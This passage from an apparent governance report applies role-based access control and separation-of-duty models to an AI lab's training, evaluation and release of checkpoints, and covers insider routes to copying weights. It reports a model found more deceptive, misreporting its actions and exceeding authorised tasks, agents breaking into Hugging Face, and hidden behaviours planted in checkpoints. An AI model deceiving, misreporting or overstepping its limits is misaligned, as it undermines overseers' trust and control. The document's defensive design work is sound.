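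Ahn and Sandhu (1999), in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, had already distinguished the two rules. Their session-based rule applies to each session separately. Their user-based rule applies to all of a person's current sessions together, which in the standard's notation would be:

∀(rs, n) ∈ DSD, ∀u ∈ USERS: |(⋃ session_roles(s)) ∩ rs| < n, for all sessions s of u

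The user-based rule would refuse Ana's second window. But neither rule prevents the following:

1. On Monday, Ana opens a session as Trainer. Her job saves a checkpoint, C1, and she logs out.
2. On Tuesday, she opens a new session as Evaluator. Only one role from the set is active, so CreateSession succeeds.
3. She signs the evaluation report on C1. Her active role has the sign permission, so CheckAccess returns true.

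Li, Tripunitara and Bizri argued that DSD constraints therefore do not seem to enforce separation of duty at all. A session belongs to one person, so a task that needs two people takes at least two sessions, and a limit on what happens inside one session cannot control who opens the next. They regarded DSD as a way to enforce least privilege instead.

ANSI partly agrees in its rationale. It says that DSD supports least privilege because people's permissions last no longer than their duties require, which it calls "timely revocation of trust". But it also presents DSD as a more flexible way to achieve a separation that a static constraint could achieve. That is true of the cash drawer, where the work ends when someone leaves the role, but not of a checkpoint, which Ana can sign a day or a year later.

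DSD is still useful to the laboratory as a least-privilege rule. When Ben covers for Fay, the constraint ({Trainer, Cluster Engineer}, 2) forces him to leave Cluster Engineer inactive while he trains, which he might otherwise forget to do. The user-based rule protects him better, because it also prevents him from having Cluster Engineer active in a second session that a malicious package might reach.

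### How senior roles get around the constraint

Li and colleagues pointed out that role hierarchies can also weaken DSD. Suppose the laboratory creates a Senior Trainer role above Trainer and a Senior Evaluator role above Evaluator, and Ana holds both senior roles. When she activates them in one session, the system accepts because neither is in the constraint's set. If the product gives a senior role the junior role's permissions without activating the junior role, Ana can now write weights and sign reports in the same session.

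A single role can have the same effect. If Hana brought back Research Lead above both Trainer and Evaluator, Jun could activate it and have both permissions at once. Unlike a static constraint, DSD adds no check when Hana creates the inheritance links or assigns Jun.

If the product activates junior roles along with a senior one and counts them, the constraint works again, and nobody can activate Research Lead. Ahn and Sandhu's formulas have the same effect because they count every role below an active one. In a product that does neither, Hana could add the senior roles to the constraint's set. That would stop Ana from combining Senior Trainer and Senior Evaluator, but Jun could still activate Research Lead, because one role doesn't reach the limit of two.

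### Checking who did the earlier steps

Researchers worked on the Monday and Tuesday problem before the standard existed. In 1988, Ravi Sandhu proposed a notation called transaction control expressions. As Ahn and Sandhu describe it, each object carries a list of steps with the role that may perform each one. When someone performs a step, their name replaces the role, so the list of permissions gradually becomes a history. A different person has to perform each step.

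For C1, the list would change like this:

| | Write | Sign | Promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Trainer | Evaluator | Releaser |
| After Monday | Ana | Evaluator | Releaser |
| After Chen signs | Ana | Chen | Releaser |
| After release | Ana | Chen | Gus |

If Ana tries to sign on Tuesday, the system finds her name in the list and rejects her signature, even though her Evaluator role is active. Sandhu's notation also allowed weighted votes for steps that need several people. For example, the laboratory could give each Evaluator a weight of one and require a total of two, so that both Chen and Dara would have to sign.

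Two years later, Nash and Poland studied a portable security device that businesses used to authorise transactions. According to Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997), the system had two separate groups of authorising officers. Each day, a manager chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed approval from both groups. Nash and Poland also proposed object-based separation, under which a different person must carry out each transaction on an object. They suggested using Sandhu's expressions to keep the transaction history.

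Simon and Zurko collected these ideas into a classification and added a version of their own, history-based separation of duty. The table applies their rules to C1 and to C2, a checkpoint that Ben trained from random weights. It counts writing and signing as one task.

| Rule | May Ana hold both roles? | May she sign C1? | May she sign C2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: the roles have no members in common | No | Only after moving from Trainer to Evaluator | Only after moving |
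| Simple dynamic: nobody has both roles active at once | Yes | Yes, as Evaluator | Yes, as Evaluator |
| Object-based: nobody acts twice on the same object | Yes | No | Only if she has never used it |
| Operational: nobody's roles cover every action in a task | No | Only after moving | Only after moving |
| History-based: nobody performs every action in a task on the same object | Yes | No | Yes |

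The object-based rule is too strict for evaluation. Chen must query a model before signing its report, but under this rule the query would use up Chen's one allowed action on that model. The rule would also stop Ana from writing to the same checkpoint twice. Simon and Zurko criticised the rule for forbidding second actions that an organisation has good reason to allow.

The effect of the history-based rule depends on how the laboratory defines the task. If the task is the whole release (writing, signing and promoting), Ana may write and sign C1 as long as Gus promotes it, because she has not performed every action. To prevent this, the laboratory has to define writing and signing as a separate task, just as it needed a separate policy for them under static separation.

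### The buyer who pays for his own order

The "only after moving" answers in the table reflect a weakness of static separation, which Li, Tripunitara and Bizri illustrated with a buyer named Bob. Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments, and Bob pays for his own order. He satisfies the static policy throughout because he never has both permissions at once, but he still does both steps.

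They suggested that the company either clear every open order that involves a permission before taking that permission away from someone, or keep a history for those orders.

Suppose Ana moves permanently from Trainer to Evaluator. If her open work must be cleared before she can start, someone else has to sign or discard every checkpoint she produced. This is practical for purchase orders, which normally close within weeks. But a training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours for 60 days produces 360 of them, and researchers may build new models on one of them years later. The history is the better remedy here, if the laboratory keeps it for as long as anyone might use the checkpoint.

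### The check step by step

In the example laboratory, the history check would work as follows:

1. **Recording the write.** When a job saves a checkpoint, the job service records the checkpoint's checksum, the time and the person who started the job. It has to record Ana's name instead of its own account, or it would appear to have written every checkpoint.
2. **Checking the signature.** When someone asks to sign a report, the system runs CheckAccess as usual. If that succeeds, it takes the checksum from the report and looks up who wrote the checkpoint.
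3. **Refusing or accepting.** The system refuses Ana for C1. It accepts Chen and records the signature with the same checksum.
4. **Checking the promotion.** When Gus asks to promote C1, the system confirms that someone has written it, that someone else has signed the report and that Gus did neither.

Simon and Zurko distinguished order-dependent steps, such as signing before promotion, from order-independent ones. If the laboratory required two signatures, Chen and Dara could sign in either order, as long as both signed before Gus promoted the checkpoint.

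The checksum matters because Ana writes weight files but signs a report, and a rule about repeated actions on one object would not connect the two. Simon and Zurko's definition covers this case because it applies to a "collection of targets", here the checkpoint and its report.

The laboratory must also keep a separate history for each checkpoint, even though it grants permissions on the whole store. If it recorded only that Ana had written to "weight files", she could never sign a report on any model. Simon and Zurko described the history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and targets, with one bit for each combination. For 2,000 staff, three actions and 300 checkpoints, that is 1.8 million bits, or 225 kilobytes. Adding names and times would take more space, but still very little compared with a single checkpoint.

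CheckAccess uses only the session, the operation and the object, so the laboratory has to add the history check elsewhere, for example in the software that accepts signatures. The policy-enhanced companion standard may help, because it accepts outside rules and, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, extends RBAC's dynamic constraints. The laboratory could also consider XACML, a language for writing access policies. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2022) describes a way to separate duties without tying them to roles, but it was an unapproved working draft in December 2022.

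The check compares names, so it would allow Ana's husband to sign the report on her checkpoint. Ahn and Sandhu noted that a company might forbid members of the same family from preparing and approving the same purchase order, and they included sets of conflicting users in their language. A laboratory could use such sets for relatives and for managers and their staff.

### When a new file is the same model

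Suppose Ben fine-tunes C1 (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and saves the result as C3. C3 has a different checksum and Ben is its only writer, so a check on that file alone would let Ana sign the report. But C3 started from the weights Ana produced, and a hidden behaviour she had trained into C1 could survive the fine-tuning. She could therefore approve her own work without Ben colluding.

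The check should therefore cover a checkpoint's ancestors, meaning the checkpoints it came from, the ones those came from and so on. Ana may sign the report on a checkpoint only if she wrote neither it nor any ancestor. If blocked(c) is the set of people who may not sign for checkpoint c, then:

blocked(c) = writers(c) ∪ ⋃ blocked(p), for all parents p of c

The job service can compute this set once, when it saves the checkpoint, from the sets it has already stored for the parents.

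| Checkpoint | How Ana or Ben made it | Writer | Parents | Blocked from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Ana trained it from random weights | Ana | None | Ana |
| C2 | Ben trained it from random weights | Ben | None | Ben |
| C3 | Ben fine-tuned C1 | Ben | C1 | Ana, Ben |
| C4 | Ben merged C2 and C3 | Ben | C2, C3 | Ana, Ben |
| C5 | Ben distilled C1 | Ben | C1, if teachers count | Ana, Ben |

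Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. C4 contains part of Ana's work through C3, so anyone blocked from signing for either of its parents is also blocked from signing for C4. Ana can sign only for C2.

Distillation is harder to classify because C5 started from random weights, not C1's, and learned from C1's answers. C5 could still learn any hidden behaviour of C1 that shows in those answers, so a laboratory that worries about tampering should treat the teacher as a parent. But training data often contains some text from earlier models, and if every such model counted, Ana might be blocked from signing for almost everything. A reasonable compromise is to count a model as a parent only when the job's purpose is to imitate it, and to list the other models in the evaluation report for Chen to consider.

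A broader rule leaves fewer people who can sign. If twelve engineers restart a training run over two months, none of them can sign for the final model or anything made from it. The laboratory can avoid this by letting the job service restart a run without adding a writer, provided that the code, data and settings have not changed. Ignoring ancestor checkpoints after a certain amount of fine-tuning would also let more people sign, but no obvious amount guarantees that a hidden behaviour has gone.

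*An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello, 2008) defines a "SoD domain" as the set of data within which conflicts can occur. A laboratory could draw the boundary differently by treating a whole family of related checkpoints as one domain. Suppose Ana fine-tunes C2 to make C6. Under the ancestor rule she may still sign for C2, because C6 is its descendant, but under a family rule she may not. The family rule makes sense if the concern is that Ana wants C2 approved so that her own project can go ahead. The ancestor rule is enough if the concern is tampering, since nothing she does to C6 can change C2.

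Signatures need a much narrower definition of "the same checkpoint". Chen's signature should cover only the exact file Chen tested, because even a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. If Ben quantizes C1 after Chen signs, the smaller file has a new checksum and needs its own report, which could be a short comparison with the original.

### What the records have to contain

For each checkpoint, the laboratory needs:

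- its checksum and the time the job saved it;
- the checksums of its parents, including any teacher model;
- the person who started the job, and anyone who changed the code, data or settings for that run;
- the checksum and signer of every evaluation report on it.

The record should also include people who didn't start the job but can shape its result. If Ana edits the training data and Ben starts the job, a record of job owners would name only Ben. In a company where hundreds of people contribute to shared training code, counting all of them would leave almost nobody eligible to sign. The company could count only changes made for the particular run, and require a second person to review changes to the shared code.

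The job service should fill in the parents itself, because Ana could leave out C1 if she entered them. The service opens the files for every job, so it can record each checkpoint a job loads, including for fine-tuning and merging. Colantonio and colleagues recommended defining conflicts between activities, such as creating and approving an invoice, instead of between individual permissions or roles. Similarly, the laboratory could treat "producing a checkpoint" as one activity, so that the rule also covers any kind of job added later.

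Distillation does not fit this method, because the job may load only a file of text that someone collected from C1 weeks earlier. The server that answers queries could label its output with the model's checksum, and the job service could copy the label into the new checkpoint's record. But the label disappears if a researcher pastes the output into a new file, so the laboratory has to rely partly on what people declare about distilled models.

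Older checkpoints may have no record. If the system treats a missing record as an empty list of writers, it blocks nobody, and Ana could sign for any early model she trained. The system should refuse all signatures on such a checkpoint, and on anything made from it, until someone other than the person who wants to sign has reconstructed the checkpoint's history.

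## Dividing the training, evaluation and release of a model

A history check can track a checkpoint as it is written, signed and promoted. But a release also depends on choices that the weight files don't record, such as which runs to start and which test results count as a pass. A laboratory has to decide who makes those choices before it can define roles for them.

### The steps and their conflicts

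The way from training run to public release has nine steps:

1. Set the thresholds, which are the test results at which the laboratory will add safeguards or hold a model back.
2. Approve the training run, with its budget and safety conditions.
3. Train the model.
4. Choose the checkpoint to put forward for release.
5. Evaluate it and sign a report on the results.
6. Write the safety report, which sets the results beside the safeguards and the remaining risks.
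7. Decide whether to release the model.
8. Deploy it on the servers that customers use.
9. Monitor it for faults and misuse.

Thresholds come first because anyone who picks a pass mark after seeing the results can fit it to them.

The nine steps form 36 possible pairs. A static rule suits a pair whose steps would conflict for every model, and a history-based rule suits a pair whose steps conflict only when the person has already worked on the model in question. Some pairs need no rule, because splitting them between people would lose more knowledge than it protects or because another step would catch the error.

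| Steps | What can go wrong if one person or team does both | Separation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Train + set thresholds | Trainers pick a mark that their next model will meet | Static, because thresholds apply to every model |
| Train + decide | People who spent months on a model judge whether it ships | Static, because anyone who trains models gains from quick releases |
| Train or evaluate + deploy | One stolen password can put an altered or untested model in front of customers | Static, because few people need both |
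| Evaluate + decide | Evaluators who want a release soften their findings, and nobody else weighs them | Static, because the pressure returns with every model |
| Deploy + monitor | An engineer switches off the logging that would show a bad deployment | Static, because the logs cover every model |
| Approve the run + train | Trainers waive the safety conditions on their own run | History-based, so a trainer may approve a colleague's run |
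| Train + evaluate | Trainers overlook or hide flaws, or train on the test questions | History-based, including ancestors, because trainers are skilled testers of other models |
| Train + write the safety report | The writer leaves out an awkward episode in training | History-based for the signature, while trainers still supply facts |
| Choose the checkpoint + evaluate | An evaluator tests many checkpoints and puts forward one that passed by luck | History-based, with every test on record |
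| Evaluate or decide + set thresholds | They move the mark once they know the results | History-based, with no changes for a model after its first test |
| Write the safety report + decide | The writer builds a case for a decision already made | History-based, with two signatures per model |
| Train or decide + monitor | They play down faults in a model they built or approved | History-based, so someone else closes each alert |
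| Train + choose the checkpoint | Trainers favour their own best work | None, because they know the checkpoints and evaluators test the chosen file |
| Approve the run + evaluate | An evaluator hesitates to fault a run they approved | None, because tests of early checkpoints are the best evidence for continuing |
| Approve the run + decide | Executives who paid for a run want to sell the result | None, because a company has one leadership, so any check must come from the board or from outside |
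| Evaluate + write the safety report or monitor | Evaluators repeat a blind spot | None, because they understand the results best and other people read the report and the logs |
| Decide + deploy | The decision maker deploys a different file | None, if the system accepts only the checksum in the signed decision |

The other 15 pairs of steps, such as choosing the checkpoint and monitoring the released model, need no rule because doing either step gives a person little power over the other one.

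Separation of duty does not fully prevent a laboratory from choosing a checkpoint that passed its tests by luck. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a laboratory tests 20 such checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. The risk is the same whether one person tests the checkpoints and picks the one that passed, or a second person picks it after reading the scores. The laboratory should name its candidate before testing, or report every checkpoint it tested.

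In the example laboratory, Gus decides on releases and also promotes the checkpoint. Hana can use static separation to keep the Releaser role apart from Trainer, Evaluator and Auditor, and use the history check to handle the conflict between Trainer and Evaluator. If Ana holds both of those roles, she and Gus together have all three release permissions, so the role assignments violate the laboratory's three-person policy. Each release would still require three people because of the history check.

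Two steps need new permissions. Jun no longer trains models, so he could hold (approve, training run). Gus could hold (write, thresholds), as long as the system applies any later change only to untested models.

### Who tests, advises and decides at the developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. It may also ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

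The arrangement is looser for thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, allows the Safety Advisory Group, which judges models, to propose changes to the framework, including the standards for judging them. The head of safety systems and the company's executives can also propose changes. OpenAI's legal team oversees such changes, the board committee sees the material ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. Those steps make a convenient change visible but do not stop it from applying to a model that OpenAI has already tested.

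OpenAI has been revising these arrangements. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. That would add a test to the approval step. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the outcome but is not required to.

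The second version of Anthropic's policy used to have the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer rule on a staff report about what a model could do. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Each report explains how Anthropic judged whether its models' benefits justified their risks, so Anthropic both makes the decision and writes the case for it.

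To address that conflict, Anthropic promises an outside review by at least one expert and "disinterested" party for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic says that since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal committees such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the plan for dealing with a model that came close to a dangerous capability.

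At the top of each company, evaluators and trainers answer to the same leadership. Outsiders know much less about who reports to whom lower down. OpenAI's governance framework lists the officers who may propose changes but not the managers of its evaluators. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). If any of those groups also trains models, some evaluators may now report to trainers.

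Anthropic has at least given staff a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in 2026 the company added a route for informal questions. An evaluator whose manager presses for a good result can use these channels, though probably only after the pressure has begun.

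### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the company's own tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

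OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the result to the press. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

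Press accounts attribute the decision only to "OpenAI". Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership would have made it, but Jain's published remarks and OpenAI's November post leave unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation or anyone argued for release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, quotes Jain describing an "extremely high bar" for models that reach users. Outsiders don't know which evaluations the model failed, so they cannot check whether OpenAI set that bar before the tests.

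The case does show that a company can act on bad results from its own staff even when doing so has a downside for the company. OpenAI gave up the launch a day before its annual developer conference and was still holding the model back in mid-November. But the case is weak evidence that internal testing is enough, because a company has no reason to announce when its leaders overruled the testers or when the testers kept quiet.

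### What permissions can and cannot make independent

The system can reject Ana's signature on her own checkpoint, but it cannot detect whether Chen signed freely. If Jun managed both Ana and Chen and told Chen that a delay would cost the team its budget, Chen's signature would still pass every check. The evaluators' independence depends on who hires, pays and promotes them, so an administrator cannot grant it as a permission. The most the system can do is list Jun and Chen as conflicting users.

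The opposite failure is an independent body whose decisions the access controls don't enforce. Suppose a board committee at the laboratory voted against a release, but Gus could still promote the checkpoint. The vote would be only advisory. It would be binding only if the system rejected the promote command until it had the committee's signed approval for that checkpoint's checksum, and if nobody in Gus's line of management could enter the approval.

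OpenAI's governance framework lists multi-party approval, which software can enforce, among the protections for unreleased weights, but the release itself rests on advice that management may reject. Anthropic's recommendations go further. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would prevent even a developer's chief executive and most privileged engineers from getting around the developer's internal rules on use. It proposes this as a standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it if other developers don't.

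Developers could also prevent any one company's leadership from controlling capability thresholds by setting them jointly. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on common thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. If adopted, the proposal would keep any single company from changing a threshold to suit a finished model.

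### Evaluators and auditors from outside

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. By December, its most visible effect was on outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the accord when they announced their evaluators, although their chief executives had promised "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company, before signing it.

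| Evaluator | Where | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, access close to an employee's, no company veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Capabilities, behaviour and resistance to attack | Early stage, limited access |
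| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether monitoring would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Access limited to that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

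METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the strongest terms. Its staff have laptops and desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR seems willing to criticize the company. By late October it had questioned the method of Anthropic's risk reporting while agreeing that the risk was low, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

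Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it for money. But developers still choose their own evaluators. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve those who review Risk Reports, which partly addresses this problem.

OpenAI's terms give assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to interview staff. OpenAI approves Apollo's interviewees in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors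 can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

OpenAI also has some control over what assessors publish. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports these terms and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That gap matters most for the division of duties, because an auditor should verify a company's account of who tested a model and who approved it.

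These evaluators can examine a model and, in most cases, publish their findings, but they cannot stop its release. To give an outsider that power, a laboratory would have to make the outsider's signature a condition of promotion, as with the board committee.

### The case against a strict split

The people who trained a model know it best, and a tester without their knowledge may test the wrong things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR argued in October that outside evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee who studies similar questions. Outside evaluators also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a third researcher spent six days on site and had to hand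 much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

A second drawback of separating evaluators from trainers is weaker testing. A model's score depends on how skilfully the tester draws out its abilities, for example by letting it reason step by step or by taking the best of several answers. Trainers are usually good at this. An evaluator who lacks this skill will underrate a dangerous model, and the laboratory will release it on the basis of an honest but wrong report. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out both techniques. Those testers worked inside the company, however, so closeness to the trainers did not prevent the mistake.

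Separation also takes time. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were improving them, and it later extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. According to Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*, it decided in November 2026 to wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successor, and six weeks before releasing its newest model to the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks significant in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

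Most of these drawbacks come from splitting knowledge between roles, which the release process doesn't require. The rule in the table bars Ana from signing for her own model. She may still explain its training data to Chen and show him how to get the best answers from it, and Chen may read the training code, because none of that lets Chen alter the weights or Ana approve them. An experienced trainer such as Ben can also evaluate Ana's model if the history check allows it. Evaluators can shorten the delay by testing early checkpoints during training, so that only the final candidate's tests hold up the release.

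This reply is weaker if Chen learns everything from Ana, since Chen would then look for the faults Ana had thought of. Von Arx made the same point about outside evaluators, who need to interview employees because they "help you find your blind spots". Chen should therefore talk to several people who worked on the run, including any who objected to something in it, and the laboratory should let Chen choose them.

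## Who may grant access to the weights

The divisions between Trainers, Evaluators and the Releaser depend on lists that Hana can change. Her Access Administrator role only lets her grant roles, not read the weights. But if nothing limits which roles she grants or to whom, she can use AssignUser to give herself the Cluster Engineer role, open a new session and copy the files.

An administrative role gives its holder permission to change roles, assignments or constraints. If Hana's role covers all the standard's administrative commands, she can reach the weights in several ways, of which assigning herself to Cluster Engineer is the most conspicuous.

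| What Hana does | Command | Who appears in a review of Cluster Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives herself the role | AssignUser | Eli, Fay, Hana |
| Invents an employee and gives that account the role | AddUser, AssignUser | Eli, Fay and a stranger |
| Makes Access Administrator senior to Cluster Engineer | AddInheritance | Eli and Fay as assigned users, and Hana only among authorized users |
| Gives Access Administrator permission to read the weight files | GrantPermission | Eli, Fay |

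If a static constraint blocked one of these steps, she could delete it with DeleteSsdSet. She could also reverse every change once the copy had finished, and anyone reviewing access the next morning would find only Eli and Fay listed as readers. The laboratory should therefore count Hana as a third reader.

### Why the standard has no rules for administrators

The standard's commands do not check who issues them, and only the optional static separation-of-duty component limits administrators. ANSI's rationale describes static constraints as restrictions on administrative operations that could undermine an organisation's wider policies, but the standard does not restrict who may delete those constraints.

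In their 2000 rebuttal, Jaeger and Tidswell asked for administrative features, but the drafters did not add them. Li and colleagues, who criticised much else in the standard, thought the drafters were right to leave them out because researchers had not yet agreed on how to administer RBAC. The omission also fits the drafters' policy of leaving out unsettled features. A laboratory therefore has to write its own rules for administrators, and researchers have proposed several models for doing so.

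### ARBAC97

*The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) uses roles to control the administrators themselves. It was designed for companies with hundreds or thousands of roles and tens of thousands of users, too many for one small security team to manage. Several systems at the time let a company delegate a few roles to a junior security officer, but the officer typically had full control of those roles and could add anyone to them, change their permissions or place them below any other role.

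ARBAC97 divides the administration of roles into three parts. The user-role part governs who may put people into roles, the permission-role part governs who may give permissions to roles, and the role-role part governs who may change the roles and their hierarchy. Sandhu and colleagues expected different people to do this work, since the owners of an application know which permissions a bank teller needs, while personnel staff know who the tellers are.

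The central rule of the user-role part is a relation called can_assign:

can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^ROLES

AR is the set of administrative roles, and CR is the set of conditions that an administrator can build from statements about holding or not holding a role. If (a, c, R) is in the relation, members of the administrative role a, or of any administrative role senior to it, may assign anyone whose current roles satisfy c to any role in R.

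In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, an engineering department runs two projects. The security officer for the first project may add any member of the department to that project's engineering roles, but may not appoint its lead. The department's security officer may appoint the lead. Even the most senior security officer must bring an outsider into the department before giving them any other role there.

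A condition can also require that the person not hold a certain role. The project's officer may make someone a production engineer only if they are not a quality engineer, and vice versa. But the department's officer, whose rule lacks this condition, can give one person both roles. A laboratory that wants to prevent anyone from holding both the Releaser and Trainer roles should therefore use a static constraint, which applies to every administrator, instead of conditions in individual rules.

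In ARBAC97, R is a range in the hierarchy. For instance, [Engineer, Project Lead) means every role from Engineer up to but not including Project Lead. If the company adds a third project, the department officer's range includes the new roles without anyone editing the rule. This is convenient for most roles but dangerous for a role that can read weights, because an administrator could gain the power to grant that role when a colleague creates it inside the administrator's range. A laboratory should name such roles one by one.

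A separate relation, can_revoke, controls who may remove people from roles, and it has no conditions. In a strong revocation, the administrator removes a person from a role and from every role senior to it. If one of those roles lies outside the administrator's range, the command has no effect. Suppose a thief steals the password of Dara, who holds Trainer and Evaluator, both senior to Researcher, and Hana may revoke Trainer but not Evaluator. If Hana strongly revokes Researcher, the account keeps both roles. Sandhu and colleagues allow a variant that removes the roles within the administrator's range, which is better when someone has stolen an account.

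The roles an administrator grants also stay in force after the administrator leaves the job. Sandhu and colleagues reasoned that people receive roles for the organisation's purposes, not at an administrator's whim, so a change in the administrator's job is no reason to revoke those roles. This makes sense when Hana moves to another team, but if the laboratory dismisses her for dishonesty, someone has to go through the log and check every grant she made.

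The permission-role part mirrors these rules. One example rule lets the department's officer give a project lead any permission the director has. In the laboratory, a similar rule could extend (read, weight files) from a role with two members to one with fifty. Sandhu and colleagues suggested putting sensitive permissions in a separate role and having every rule exclude that role's permissions.

In the role-role part, a relation called can_modify lets an administrator create and delete roles and add and remove links within a range. Roles inside the range may connect to the rest of the hierarchy only through the range's two end points. Without this restriction, an administrator who linked two roles inside the range could unintentionally make one role outside it senior to another.

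ARBAC97 also prevents administrators from deleting a role that one of its rules uses as an end point. They can deactivate the role instead, so that nobody can activate it in a session, but senior roles still inherit its permissions. If a Backup Operator role were deactivated, members of roles senior to it could therefore still read the weights.

### Administrative scope

Sandhu and colleagues called ARBAC97 "very practical" because they and others had built the user-role part on Oracle, Unix and Windows NT, though nobody had yet built the role-role part. In *Administrative Scope*, Crampton and Loizou (2003) thought the whole model was unlikely to be practical and that its restrictions on the hierarchy made it much less useful. They proposed computing each role's authority from the hierarchy itself.

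Let ↑s mean the role s and every role senior to it, and ↓r mean r and every role junior to it. The administrative scope of r is:

S(r) = {s ∈ ROLES | r ≥ s, ↑s \ ↑r ⊆ ↓r}

The backslash means "without". In words, r may administer s if r is the same role as s or senior to it, and every path upwards from s passes through r. A change to s then cannot affect anyone outside r's part of the hierarchy.

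Suppose the laboratory creates a Cluster Lead role above Cluster Engineer. The only path up from Cluster Engineer goes through Cluster Lead, so Cluster Engineer is in Cluster Lead's scope. Then Hana adds the debugging link that makes Trainer senior to Cluster Engineer. Another path now goes up through Trainer, so Cluster Engineer is no longer in Cluster Lead's scope. This is sensible because Ana and Ben would now also receive any permission that the Cluster Lead added to Cluster Engineer. Only someone in a role above both Trainer and Cluster Lead could add such a permission.

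ARBAC97 would block the debugging link if Cluster Engineer were inside a range and Trainer were outside it. For a role that can read the weights, blocking the link is safer, since it would let Ana and Ben read them as well. Crampton and Loizou considered such restrictions excessive, and for most roles they have a point. Another drawback of administrative scope is that the Cluster Lead inherits permission to read the files, because its authority over Cluster Engineer comes from being the senior role. Crampton and Loizou wrote that their model can work with hierarchies that pass on fewer permissions, and a laboratory would need that version.

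### Two harmless rules that combine

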